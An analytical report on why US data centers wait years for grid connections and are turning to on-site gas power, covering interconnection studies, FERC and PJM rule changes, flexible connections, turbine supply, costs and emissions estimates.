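Only the first row resembles a halt. It requires the grid share to stop rising immediately and developers to build no on-site power. Even then, existing data centers keep running and total data center power still grows slowly. In the fourth row, the grid share rises to 8% and on-site power reaches the level implied by S&P Global's expectation. Data center power then grows 17% a year, only slightly below Howden's long-run average. That would be slower than the 25% growth in 2025, but data center power would still more than double in five years.

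The numbers therefore fit a slowdown with a partial shift to on-site power much better than a halt, but they aren't enough to predict the size of the slowdown. Every row uses rated capacity, which overstates what the grid can reliably supply at peak demand, and a shortage of turbines or transformers could keep growth below all of these rates.

The effects would also vary by location. A developer in a crowded market can wait years for a grid connection, pay for on-site power or build elsewhere. Many are choosing to build elsewhere, and S&P Global estimates that about two-thirds of newly planned capacity is outside the traditional hubs, in places where power is easier to get. For its owner, a project that has to wait until 2033 has effectively halted, even while total US capacity keeps rising.

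Owners who pay to avoid the wait can probably bear the extra cost, though it is large. At $80 per megawatt-hour above the grid price, electricity for a 1 GW campus running all year would cost about $700 million more. Building and equipping an AI campus of that size costs tens of billions of dollars, so leaving it idle for several years could easily cost its owner more than the electricity would.

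## Why connecting a data center to the grid takes years

A data center takes about two years to build, but connecting a large one to the grid often takes four or more. The 1 GW campus from the earlier examples shows what takes so long.

### From application to full power

The developer starts by asking the local utility for 1 GW at a given site by a given date. The application normally includes a forecast of how the load will grow as each building opens, since a campus this size may take several years to reach its full demand. In much of the country, the utility also has to involve a regional grid operator such as PJM, because a customer this large affects the network well beyond the utility's own wires.

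Engineers then add the campus to a computer model of the network and simulate the hours when supply is tightest. They remove one line or power plant at a time and check whether anything else would overload. They also test what would happen if the campus suddenly stopped drawing power, which can raise the voltage across a district. The study produces a list of upgrades, which might include a new substation, heavier wires on 20 miles of existing line, and bigger circuit breakers (switches that cut the current when something goes wrong) at nearby substations.

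How long the study takes depends heavily on the region. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, won approval in January 2026 for a process that aims to reach a decision within 90 days, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). PJM's own timeline for studying new power plants and service to large customers is two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

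Upgrades on land the utility already owns need few permits, but a new transmission line can require approval from state regulators, an environmental review and agreements with hundreds of landowners. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, began planning it in 2006 and started construction in 2023.

The next delay is getting equipment. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey that found large transformers take an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, from order to delivery. The largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144 weeks. The site can be prepared in the meantime, but only if the utility can find crews. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled labor and equipment are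 threatening even projects backed by large technology companies.

Once the equipment is in place, the utility tests it and starts supplying power to the campus, usually in stages. The first building might get 100 MW while crews are still working on lines farther away, and the campus gets its full gigawatt only when the last upgrade is finished.

The table below adds up the time each stage takes for a campus that needs a new substation but no long new line. The study times are PJM's proposed and current ones, and the equipment time comes from the Wood Mackenzie survey. The other two rows are rough estimates.

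| Stage | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Application and study | 12 months | 24 months |
| Contract and deposits | 3 months | 6 months |
| Transformer delivery, with permits and site work in parallel | 30 months | 30 months |
| Installation, testing and energization | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 51 months | 66 months |

A data center that took two years to build would wait another 27 to 42 months for full power if construction began on the day the developer applied for a grid connection. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) describes a wider gap, with one to three years for the building and five to 15 for the grid infrastructure. The upper end of the grid range applies only to projects that need a major new transmission line.

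Developers can shorten the wait by ordering power equipment early. Global Data Center Hub reports that they now buy it years before a project has a customer or final approval. If the transformers are already on order when the study begins, both totals in the table fall to about 36 months, but the developer risks buying expensive transformers it has no site for.

### What the 72 months measures

Lisay reported for Insurance Business that the delay can be up to 72 months. That figure is almost certainly the top of the two-to-six-year range in ServerNews's account of the Howden analysis. The range was for the largest projects, so it would be a mistake to treat 72 months as typical.

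Lisay's summary describes the 72 months as an addition to build times, which would turn a two-year project into an eight-year one. Howden may instead have meant the figure as the whole wait for a grid connection, much of which overlaps with construction.

The second reading fits the other evidence better. A connection that takes 51 to 66 months adds only 27 to 42 months to a two-year build. To add 72 months, the connection would have to take eight years, longer than the seven-year maximum Rabobank reports. Waits of that length occur where a campus needs a new line. The literal reading is therefore possible, but it would describe very few projects.

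### Why utilities build slowly

In Arshad's article, Gramlich plausibly attributes the delays to utilities falling out of practice during 25 years of flat demand. A utility that connected one big factory every few years needed few planners who knew how, and many of them have since retired. Transformer makers had little reason to expand their factories when most of their orders were for replacements.

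Flat demand can't be the whole explanation, though. Gramlich's own firm, Grid Strategies, counted 55 miles of new high-voltage lines (345 kilovolts and above) in 2023, compared with an average of about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s, when demand was already flat. At that time, Texas was building lines to its wind farms under a state plan that settled in advance where they would go and who would pay for them. Elsewhere, disputes over routes and costs can hold up a line for years, even when the utility is experienced.

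### The separate queue for power plants

New power plants also need grid connections, and they wait in their own queues. Berkeley Lab counted about 2,300 GW of proposed plants and batteries in these queues at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of all existing US plants. A typical plant completed in 2023 had taken about five years from application to operation. Only about 13% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

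Projects that drop out delay the others. Suppose three solar farms apply to connect to the same line, and the study finds that together they would overload it. The engineers assign each farm a third of the cost of an upgrade. If one farm withdraws, the engineers have to repeat the study, because the other two may owe a larger share or need a different upgrade. The higher cost can lead a second farm to withdraw, which requires yet another study.

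PJM now studies power plants in groups, called cycles, to limit this. But a project that misses a cycle has to wait for the next one. The reactor developer Oklo said missing the current cycle would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, rejected Oklo's request to reinstate the project (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

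The queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid can also affect data centers. A utility may finish a campus's substation and lines on time but still be unable to promise it a full gigawatt on a January morning, because the plants that would supply the power are not yet connected. This is one reason developers turn to on-site power.

In June 2026, FERC approved a fast track for power plants in PJM. PJM's members had discussed several versions, but none won enough support for a formal recommendation, so the board proposed its own (FERC 2026). Under the terms summarized by Orrick, PJM can take up to ten projects a year, each of at least 250 MW and able to start operating within three years. It expects to go from application to signed agreement in about ten months. A developer must control the whole site and put down $15,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a 1 GW plant, plus a $500,000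 study deposit.

Ten plants of the minimum size would add 2.5 GW, while 451 Research expected data center demand in Virginia alone to grow by about 3.6 GW in 2026. Larger plants would help more, but the fast track expires at the end of 2027, and none of its projects will produce power for some time.

### Speculative and duplicate requests

Many of the data centers in utilities' queues will never be built. A developer that wants one campus may apply to five utilities and build wherever it gets power first. Others apply with no customer or financing, hoping to sell a site that comes with a place in the queue. Both strategies make sense when an application costs little compared with what an early connection is worth.

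Each utility sees only its own applications, so the same campus can appear in five utilities' forecasts. Engineers spend time studying all five applications and may plan upgrades that nobody will need. Real projects queued behind speculative ones wait longer.

By late 2025, large customers had asked to connect more than 200 GW to Texas's main grid, whose record demand was about 85 GW. The requests totaled over three times the power that 451 Research estimates all US data centers drew from the grid in 2025.

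In a more recent example, PJM planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply, mainly for data centers. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A change that large is a good reason to be careful with any estimate of 2030 demand that relies on utility queues.

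Utilities also have a weak incentive to question the applications they get. Regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build, so higher demand forecasts can justify more spending, which brings more profit. In *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, Martucci (2026) lists this profit model among the factors that complicate weeding out speculative projects, along with public opposition and changing state policies.

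### Which remedies work

The most common remedies are readiness tests, financial commitments and group studies. A readiness test might require a developer to show that it controls the land and has the main permits. A financial commitment puts the developer's money at risk through fees, deposits or minimum bills. In a group study, engineers assess many applicants at once instead of redoing the work each time one of them leaves.

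In November 2026, BloombergNEF reviewed these and other policies in 17 markets and found most of the policies too new to judge. The evidence is strongest for financial commitments. BloombergNEF's main example is Ohio Power, whose special rates for large customers cut the demand they had requested from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Under those rates, a new data center must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years.

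This is good evidence that requiring applicants to put money at risk removes weak applications, but weaker evidence that it speeds up connections. Some of the missing 17 GW may have been serious projects that found better terms in another state. The remaining projects still need transformers and lines, and a shorter queue doesn't make those arrive sooner.

Readiness tests are simple to run and place almost no burden on credible developers, but BloombergNEF found little evidence that they speed up connections. This is probably because speculators can pass them too. An option on land is fairly cheap, whereas a deposit of tens of millions of dollars is hard to pay at each of five utilities. The review also looked at Batch Zero, the first group study of large customers in Texas, and found no evidence yet of a benefit.

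BloombergNEF says that requiring data centers to bring new generation onto the grid can also speed up their access, though in many parts of the US developers can meet such a requirement by paying for new gas plants. The requirement directly addresses the supply shortage, but the new plants then have to wait in their own queue to connect.

### How a flexible connection works

A flexible connection avoids some of this wait by changing what the utility has to promise. Suppose a regional grid can reliably supply 20 GW, and its existing customers use 19.6 GW in the year's hour of highest demand. That leaves only 400 MW for new demand, so the utility can't offer the 1 GW campus a normal connection until someone builds more power plants or lines.

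In most hours the grid has far more room. Suppose existing demand rises above 19 GW in only 60 hours a year. If the campus agrees to cut its draw in those hours, by 600 MW in the worst one and by 300 MW on average, the grid never has to supply more than 20 GW. The campus gives up:

60 hours × 300 MW = 18,000 megawatt-hours

The cuts affect about 0.7% of the hours in the year and reduce the campus's annual electricity use of 8.76 million megawatt-hours by about 0.2%.

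Norris and colleagues at Duke University applied this reasoning to most of the country in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took nine years of hourly demand from 22 regions, covering about 95% of US peak demand, and calculated how much constant new load each could take without exceeding its existing peak. The regions could take 76 GW in total if the new customers accepted cuts of 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption, 98 GW with cuts of 0.5%, and 126 GW with cuts of 1%. The average cut lasted about two hours, and in most of the affected hours the new customers could keep at least half of their load running.

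The 98 GW is more than the 89 GW that data centers would add by 2030 at Howden's growth rate. But the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It leaves out limits on transmission within each region, and the spare capacity isn't always where developers want to build. It also depends on power plants being available in hours when they haven't had to run before, including the spring and autumn weeks when many owners shut them down for maintenance.

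With a flexible connection, a campus can avoid waiting for new power plants and for upgrades farther out on the network. It still has to wait for transformers, because it needs its own substation.

### Will operators switch off expensive chips?

Leaving chips idle during power cuts looks much less expensive than waiting for a normal connection, although the usual objection is that no one who has spent tens of billions of dollars on chips will agree to idle them. If the campus earned $10 billion a year and lost revenue in proportion to the power it gave up, the cuts in the example would cost it about $20 million a year. Waiting one more year for a normal connection would cost it the full $10 billion, less whatever it saved on running costs.

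The harder part of the objection is that some work can't stop. An operator can pause the training of an AI model, save its progress and resume a few hours later, but it can't do that with a hospital's records system or a chatbot's reply to a waiting user. Many data center owners have also promised their tenants almost uninterrupted service. And because the 0.2% figure is an average, a severe winter could still bring cuts lasting days.

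*Data centres for grids* (2026), by the energy think tank Ember, estimates that only 3% of data center capacity is available for shifting work to other times or places. For the 1 GW campus, that is 30 MW, a twentieth of what it would have to cut in the worst hour. Ember finds that on-site generation relieves the grid more than shifting work does, and that the two work best together. The 3% estimate relies on assumptions from earlier literature because data on how data centers run is scarce.

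Trials suggest that some AI sites can do much better than 3%. In Phoenix in 2025, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during a period of high demand. It slowed or paused the less urgent jobs while keeping performance within agreed limits. Google has reduced AI computing for a utility in Omaha when the grid was strained, and in August 2025 it announced agreements to do the same with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

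These results conflict with Ember's less than they seem to, because the Phoenix trial used one small cluster with a suitable mix of jobs, while Ember's 3% is for data centers in general. Even a 25% cut would give the 1 GW campus only 250 MW of the 600 MW it needs, and the other 350 MW would have to come from batteries or generators. Because the chips could keep running on that power, flexible connections are considerably easier to accept than the objection implies. But owners have to pay for the equipment, and air quality permits limit how long most diesel generators can run.

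### Current rules for large customers

As of early December 2026, the United States has no single federal rule for connecting data centers to the grid. States oversee most electricity sales to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, and a 1 GW campus involves both.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. It proposed to define a large customer as a single site with peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at 69 kilovolts or more. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any operator's rules. But Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that FERC commissioner David LaCerte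 said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

The major operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM's proposal would study power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexibility, bringing new capacity and making costs clearer, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. PJM would also require money and proof of readiness earlier, and would offer temporary service while upgrades are built. It has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

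Some large electricity buyers dislike the plan. In the opinion piece *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that it would slow down both new plants and new customers. A combined study carries that risk because if a power plant or data center withdraws, the results could change for everyone else in the group. Stricter deposits should reduce withdrawals, but PJM has no experience studying power plants and data centers together.

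This is PJM's second attempt. Its independent market monitor had wanted a queue that would keep large customers off the grid until there was enough generation and transmission for them. PJM's board chose a milder package, RTO Insider reported, in which these customers would either bring their own capacity or accept cuts to their power. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of the package on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. For now, PJM has no general scheme that lets a new data center connect early if it agrees to have its power cut first.

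PJM has options for data centers built beside power plants. A campus that has 600 MW of its own turbines can reserve 400 MW from the grid, and PJM then plans for only that amount. The campus pays a penalty if it takes more. It can also buy service that PJM may cut before cutting other customers' service. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that such arrangements could avoid expensive upgrades and long construction delays.

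Since June 2026, the Southwest Power Pool's rules have let large customers take interruptible service for up to seven years while crews build the upgrades needed for a normal connection. The longest waits reported in the country are about that long, so a data center there could in principle operate throughout the delay.

Texas makes its own rules because its main grid lies almost entirely within the state and largely outside FERC's authority. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to drop this one. Those that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their power when a shortage forces it to impose blackouts. The disclosure rule targets duplicate requests only within the state, so a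 developer can still apply in both Texas and Ohio.

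## Gas plants built for data centers

Most developers who build their own power plants choose gas. Lisay reported Howden's finding that slow grid growth is pushing operators toward on-site generation, which brings new risks to insure. TechRadar listed gas turbines and small nuclear reactors as the equipment, and said they "have their own issues". Most figures on the size, cost and emissions of the gas plants come from energy analysts and equipment makers rather than Howden.

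### Five kinds of equipment

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The large H-class and J-class models produce roughly 300 to 570 MW each. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, which raises the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity from about 40% to about 60%. According to Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?*, 63% of planned US gas projects are combined-cycle plants.

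Large gas turbines are hard to get. Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, put delivery of new gas turbine orders at 2032, and S&P Global reported that Mitsubishi was signing contracts for 2031 to 2034. In *Managing Technological Risk in the Age of Advanced Gas Turbines*, the insurance broker Aon more optimistically estimates that deploying a large turbine takes two to four years at a grid-connected plant and less beside a data center. Given the current backlog, that timeline is plausible only for a developer already in a manufacturer's queue.

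Smaller turbines produce about 5 to 60 MW. Many are aeroderivative, meaning adapted from aircraft engines. Cook (2025), in *Surging Gas Turbine Demand Fueled by Data Center, AI Growth*, noted that buyers like them because they can raise their output quickly. They usually run without a steam turbine, so they burn more gas for the same electricity.

Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, much as a truck engine burns diesel. Accelleron's *How turbocharged engines are providing critical infrastructure resilience* argues that they start fast and respond well to changes in load, so a site needs fewer batteries. Accelleron has a commercial interest in this claim because it makes turbochargers for these engines. The claim is still credible, since an operator can start or stop a few engines at a time and keep the rest near full output.

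Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They produce little smog and come in small modules that crews can install quickly. However, they work best at a steady output. POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026) reports that the data center company Equinix and the manufacturer Bloom Energy have passed 100 MW of on-site fuel cells after ten years together. A 1 GW campus would need ten times that.

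The oldest technology is a boiler that makes steam for a steam turbine, as in a coal plant. Robb found that AI data centers are turning to packaged boilers, which are largely assembled at the factory, to avoid the wait for gas turbines. Plants that use these boilers convert less of their fuel to electricity than combined-cycle plants do.

| Equipment | Typical unit | Delivery of a new order | Main use |
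|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 300–570 MW | 2031–34 | Permanent plants for the largest campuses |
| Smaller gas turbine | 5–60 MW | 2–4 years | Early power, often until a grid connection arrives |
| Piston engine | 1–20 MW | 1.5–3 years | Sites with changing loads, built in stages |
| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW, in groups | Under 1 year | Steady supply where air rules are strict |
| Boiler and steam turbine | 20–300 MW | 2–3 years | Steady supply without a gas turbine |

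The delivery times for everything except large turbines are rough estimates, and they lengthen as orders build up.

### Spare units at a site without a grid link

How many spares an isolated campus needs depends on how often its turbines fail. Suppose the campus needs 1 GW at all times and each of its 100 MW turbines is available 95% of the time, with breakdowns unrelated to one another. The chance that all ten turbines in a ten-turbine plant are working is:

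0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The campus would therefore be short of power 40% of the time, or about 3,500 hours a year. With twelve turbines, it would be short whenever more than two were out of service, about 170 hours a year. Fourteen turbines would cut that to about four hours.

Even four hours of downtime is more than many data centers' guarantees to customers allow. The calculation overstates the risk of an outage in that operators can schedule maintenance for periods of low demand, but it also leaves out the chance that a frozen gas pipeline could stop all fourteen turbines at once.

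Smaller units reduce the need for spare capacity. With the same availability, 440 piston engines of 2.5 MW each would be more reliable than the fourteen turbines. They would exceed the campus's needs by only 10%, compared with 40% for the turbines. With 500 MW turbines, the owner would need 50% extra capacity, a third machine, just to cover the loss of one.

When a generator fails, batteries supply power until a spare unit starts. If a 100 MW turbine fails and its replacement takes ten minutes to reach full output, the batteries must supply about 17 megawatt-hours. They must also respond almost instantly, or the remaining generators slow down under the extra load and may disconnect to prevent damage.

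### How AI computing strains the equipment

When a company trains an AI model, hundreds of thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reported that these swings are breaking batteries, generators and cooling equipment or shortening their lives. Shannon Miller, founder of the power equipment company Mainspring Energy, told Malik that half the load of a 1 GW data center can switch on and off every few seconds.

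A 500 MW swing in load is small relative to the public grid's total output, but it is half the output of an isolated campus that generates 1,000 MW. A sudden fall in load makes the generators speed up, and a sudden rise slows them. Repeated changes also twist shafts and heat and cool metal parts. Amber Villegas-Williamson of the Uptime Institute, which advises on data center standards, compared the effect to over-revving a car.

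Batteries can absorb the swings. If the load alternates between 500 MW and 1 GW every three seconds, the generators can hold steady at the average of 750 MW. The batteries supply 250 MW during each peak and take in the same amount during each trough:

250 MW × 3 seconds ≈ 0.2 megawatt-hours

That is about as much electricity as an average American home uses in a week, so the batteries don't need to store much. But they have to deliver a quarter of the campus's maximum load and switch between charging and discharging 28,800 times a day, which helps explain why Malik's sources see batteries wearing out.

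Equipment makers are selling other remedies too. Brad Witter of the generator company Generac, interviewed in *Spiky AI Loads Are Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power* (Larson, 2026), recommended batteries with grid-forming inverters. These inverters set the voltage and frequency themselves instead of following the generators. Software can also keep chips busy with dummy calculations during pauses, but this wastes electricity.

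Tony Lenoir of 451 Research said in S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) that a training run cut off by an outage generally has to start again from the beginning. The largest developers, however, save their progress at regular intervals and lose only the work since the last save, though they still lose income while the chips are idle.

### Proposed, under construction and operating

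BloombergNEF has tracked 181 GW of gas plants proposed beside data centers worldwide, including 165 GW (91%) in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). BloombergNEF treats the total as a sign of the potential scale, not a forecast of what developers will build.

Other counts vary widely. The research group Global Energy Monitor found 189 GW planned in the United States by mid-2026, roughly double the total six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, counted 143 GW at 74 plants, as Enerdata's *Research identifies 74 US gas-fired projects (143 GW)* reports. The data company Cleanview counted just over 100 GW in October 2026, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* by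 its founder, Thomas (2026). The totals probably differ because the groups have different standards for how firm a plan must be before they include it. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor told Axios that it was "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals had a real chance.

Existing capacity is tiny by comparison. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* reported these BloombergNEF figures for operating and unfinished plants. The November total is in the last row.

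| Status | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Operating worldwide | 2 GW | March 2026 |
| Under construction | about 7.5 GW | March 2026 |
| All announced US proposals | 165 GW | November 2026 |

Thomas found that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. If Cleanview's June figure for capacity under construction was close to BloombergNEF's 7.5 GW, about 30 GW was being built by October. Cleanview expected about 3 GW to be operating in the United States by the end of 2026.

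To reach the 110 GW in Howden's 2030 scenario, developers would have to finish two-thirds of all announced US capacity. Starting from 3 GW, they would need to complete about 27 GW a year for four years. That is about half of the 53 GW that developers added to the US grid in 2025 from all types of power plants.

Past experience suggests that far less than the proposed 165 GW will be built. About 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation, according to Thomas's estimate in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects*. At that rate, about 50 GW would be completed. S&P Global similarly expects about 50 GW within five years from the 180 GW of projects it tracks that would pair data centers with a power supply. The two figures may agree partly by chance, since the 30% comes from ordinary power plants. Data center owners have more money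 than most developers and more reason to hurry, but many of their proposals are more speculative.

In *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook*, BloombergNEF could match only 56% of 124 GW of announced on-site gas capacity to a target year. It also concluded that data centers can't grow as fast as it forecasts unless on-site gas plays a significant role. Gas plants can therefore matter a great deal to the industry's growth even if they supply less than half of Howden's 110 GW.

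### What on-site power costs

At S&P Global's estimate of $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, on-site power costs at least $80 more than large customers typically pay the utility. A 1 GW campus running at 80% of its maximum load all year would use:

1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7 TWh

The extra $80 per megawatt-hour would then cost about $560 million a year.

If the campus earned $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example of a flexible connection, it would earn $560 million in about 20 days. Over a 27- to 42-month wait for a grid connection, on-site power would cost an extra $1.3 billion to $2 billion and let the owner collect $23 billion to $35 billion in revenue.

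Revenue overstates what an owner loses by waiting, because a campus has expenses and the owner can also put off buying the chips. On these figures, on-site power is worth its extra cost if the campus keeps more than about 6% of its revenue after paying for everything else. Most owners of AI campuses expect to keep far more, which explains why they accept such a high price. A campus that can't find enough customers might not keep enough to justify it.

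The cost per megawatt-hour depends on how many years the plant runs. Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch* put the cost of new combined-cycle plants at nearly $2,800 per kilowatt in late 2025, three times the 2021 level. At that price, a 1 GW plant costs $2.8 billion before any spares. Ignoring interest, the construction cost comes to $80 per megawatt-hour if the plant runs for five years and $20 if it runs for twenty.

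This is why BloombergNEF worries that temporary plants will become permanent. Once the owner has paid for the plant, only fuel and maintenance costs matter. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for an efficient combined-cycle plant costs less than $30 per megawatt-hour, well below grid power at $80.

But the owner may have to pay for the grid connection anyway, through a minimum bill like Ohio Power's, and would then save little by leaving its grid power unused. Small turbines also burn more fuel for the same output and need more maintenance. The risk of permanent use is therefore highest for large, efficient plants in places without such minimum bills.

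### Real projects and the "funneling millions" claim

In New Albany, Ohio, Meta and the data center company EdgeConneX are adding a combined 736 MW of gas generation, which gives Ohio the most on-site capacity under construction of any state, according to Cleanview. The pipeline company Williams is building Meta's share, two plants totaling 400 MW, and estimates its own spending at about $2 billion. That is about $5,000 per kilowatt, far above the average for a combined-cycle plant, probably in part because the site needs spare units.

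The largest project is at Homer City, Pennsylvania, where developers are building a 4.5 GW gas plant on the site of a retired coal plant. According to Cleanview's review of planned gas plants, the plant is expected to power a new data center campus. When the developers announced the project in 2025, they estimated that the plant and site work would cost more than $10 billion.

Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI, has ordered 29 turbines from the aircraft company Boom Supersonic for $1.25 billion, according to AllMind AI's *Data centers are scrambling to power the AI boom with natural gas*. The turbines are rated at 42 MW each, or about 1.2 GW in total. Boom had never supplied a power plant before this deal, so the order carries more risk of delay than one from an established manufacturer.

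A few sites are already running. Thomas describes the gas piston-engine plant at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, as one of the country's largest operating on-site projects. According to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*, the only fully off-grid site built so far is SpaceX's Colossus 2, which uses gas turbines and batteries. Thomas also reports that between June and October 2026, Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power to one of the largest.

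TechRadar's phrase "funneling millions" greatly understates the spending. The smallest disclosed figure among the three projects is $1.25 billion, which covers only the turbines. At $2,800 per kilowatt, the 7.5 GW under construction in March 2026 would cost about $21 billion. "AI companies" is also a loose description of who is spending the money, since Williams is paying for Meta's plants up front and will recover the cost by selling Meta the electricity.

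### Turbines, pipelines and air permits

Energy Central reported in November 2025 that three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy, control more than 70% of gas turbine production, and that some US utilities were securing turbines for delivery in 2030. By September 2026, Robb was reporting delivery in 2032, which made the wait a little over a year longer.

A large turbine ordered in late 2026 will arrive too late for Howden's 2030 scenario, so the 110 GW would have to come from turbines that developers have already reserved and from smaller equipment. The backlog also removes much of the reason for building on site. Even with the seven-year wait that Rabobank reports, a developer that applies for a grid connection in 2026 should get it by 2033, only a year after the turbine arrives and well before the plant has paid for itself.

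Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously because US power companies ordered far more turbines than they needed in the early 2000s and then canceled orders. The supply of turbine blades also limits expansion, since only a few foundries can cast blades that survive extreme heat.

Gas supply limits where developers can build. An efficient gas plant supplying a 1 GW campus at 80% load burns about 130 million cubic feet a day, as much as roughly 750,000 average homes that use gas. Few existing pipelines have that much to spare at a given site, and a new pipeline needs its own permits and land. Cleanview found that five states, led by Texas, account for 83% of proposed on-site capacity, and that developers favor places that are near gas fields and have rules that allow fast construction.

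Air permits are another constraint. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally needs a major permit before construction starts. The limit is lower for some types of plant and in areas with polluted air. A 1 GW turbine plant without catalysts in its exhaust would emit over a thousand tons a year, so developers have to install controls and often wait a year or more for approval.

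Some developers have looked for shortcuts in permitting. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, xAI, now part of SpaceX, chose a site on the Tennessee-Mississippi border to improve its odds of getting an early permit. Mississippi allowed a gigawatt-scale plant when Tennessee could not do so in time. Latitude Media reported that some of the generators at xAI's Colossus 2 data center lacked permits. Such shortcuts can save months, but they make lawsuits more likely, and TechRadar noted that the Democrats' new majorities in Congress could make it harder for the Trump administration to exempt power plants from environmental rules.

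Developers can build many on-site gas plants without approval from utilities or grid operators, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026). This speeds up construction, but it also means planners may learn late how much backup power these sites will need from the grid.

### Why the emissions estimates differ

Estimates of the plants' greenhouse gas emissions range from BloombergNEF's 345 million tons a year to the Environmental Integrity Project's 662 million. The second estimate is almost twice as high even though it covers less capacity. Per gigawatt, the figures are:

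| Estimate | Capacity | Emissions per year | Per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | 165 GW | 345 million tons | 2.1 million tons |
| Environmental Integrity Project | 143 GW | 662 million tons | 4.6 million tons |

The estimates probably differ because the groups expect the plants to run for different amounts of time. A 1 GW plant that ran at full power all year would emit roughly 3 to 5 million tons, depending on its efficiency. The Environmental Integrity Project's figure is near the top of that range, which is consistent with using the maximum that each plant could emit. BloombergNEF's figure fits plants that run for part of the year or keep some units in reserve. The lower figure is more realistic because isolated campuses need spare units.

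Both figures assume that developers build every plant, so neither is a forecast. If they build 30% of the 165 GW, emissions by BloombergNEF's method would be about 100 million tons a year, or around 7% of what US power plants emit now.

The percentages in press coverage also need careful reading. Fortune's headline 20% comes from Bloomberg's calculation for 126 GW of planned plants. BloombergNEF's November report gives an increase equal to 10% of the power sector's 2025 emissions, but its 345 million tons would be nearly a quarter of those emissions. The 10% figure most likely subtracts what grid plants would have emitted to supply the same electricity. This net figure better measures the harm from building plants on site, while the gross 345 million tons is closer to the effect of the data centers themselves.

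### "Bring your own power" rules

The industry uses "bring your own power" for any data center that arranges new generation for itself. Arshad applied it to technology companies moving into the energy business. BloombergNEF uses the similar term "bring your own generation" more narrowly, for rules that require data centers to bring new plants onto the grid to offset their demand. Under such a rule, the plant can be many miles from the campus, and other customers can use its output when the campus doesn't need it.

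Some US states now have such requirements, and Arshad named Delaware, which acted in August 2026, as the first. Patel (2026), in *POWER Digest [September 2026]*, reported that the Australian Energy Market Commission had urged ministers to require large data centers to bring power when they connect to the country's main eastern grid.

What developers build depends on how the rules are written. If a rule counts rated capacity, a 1 GW campus can satisfy it with 1 GW of solar panels and still need the grid's other plants every night. If it counts only the capacity planners can rely on when supply is tightest, the campus needs about 1.3 GW of gas plants by PJM's ratings, or close to 10 GW of solar panels without storage. A rule can also address the energy source. BloombergNEF found that Ireland's rules are likely to encourage gas plants, but data centers there must match 80% of their annual demand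 with additional renewable energy.

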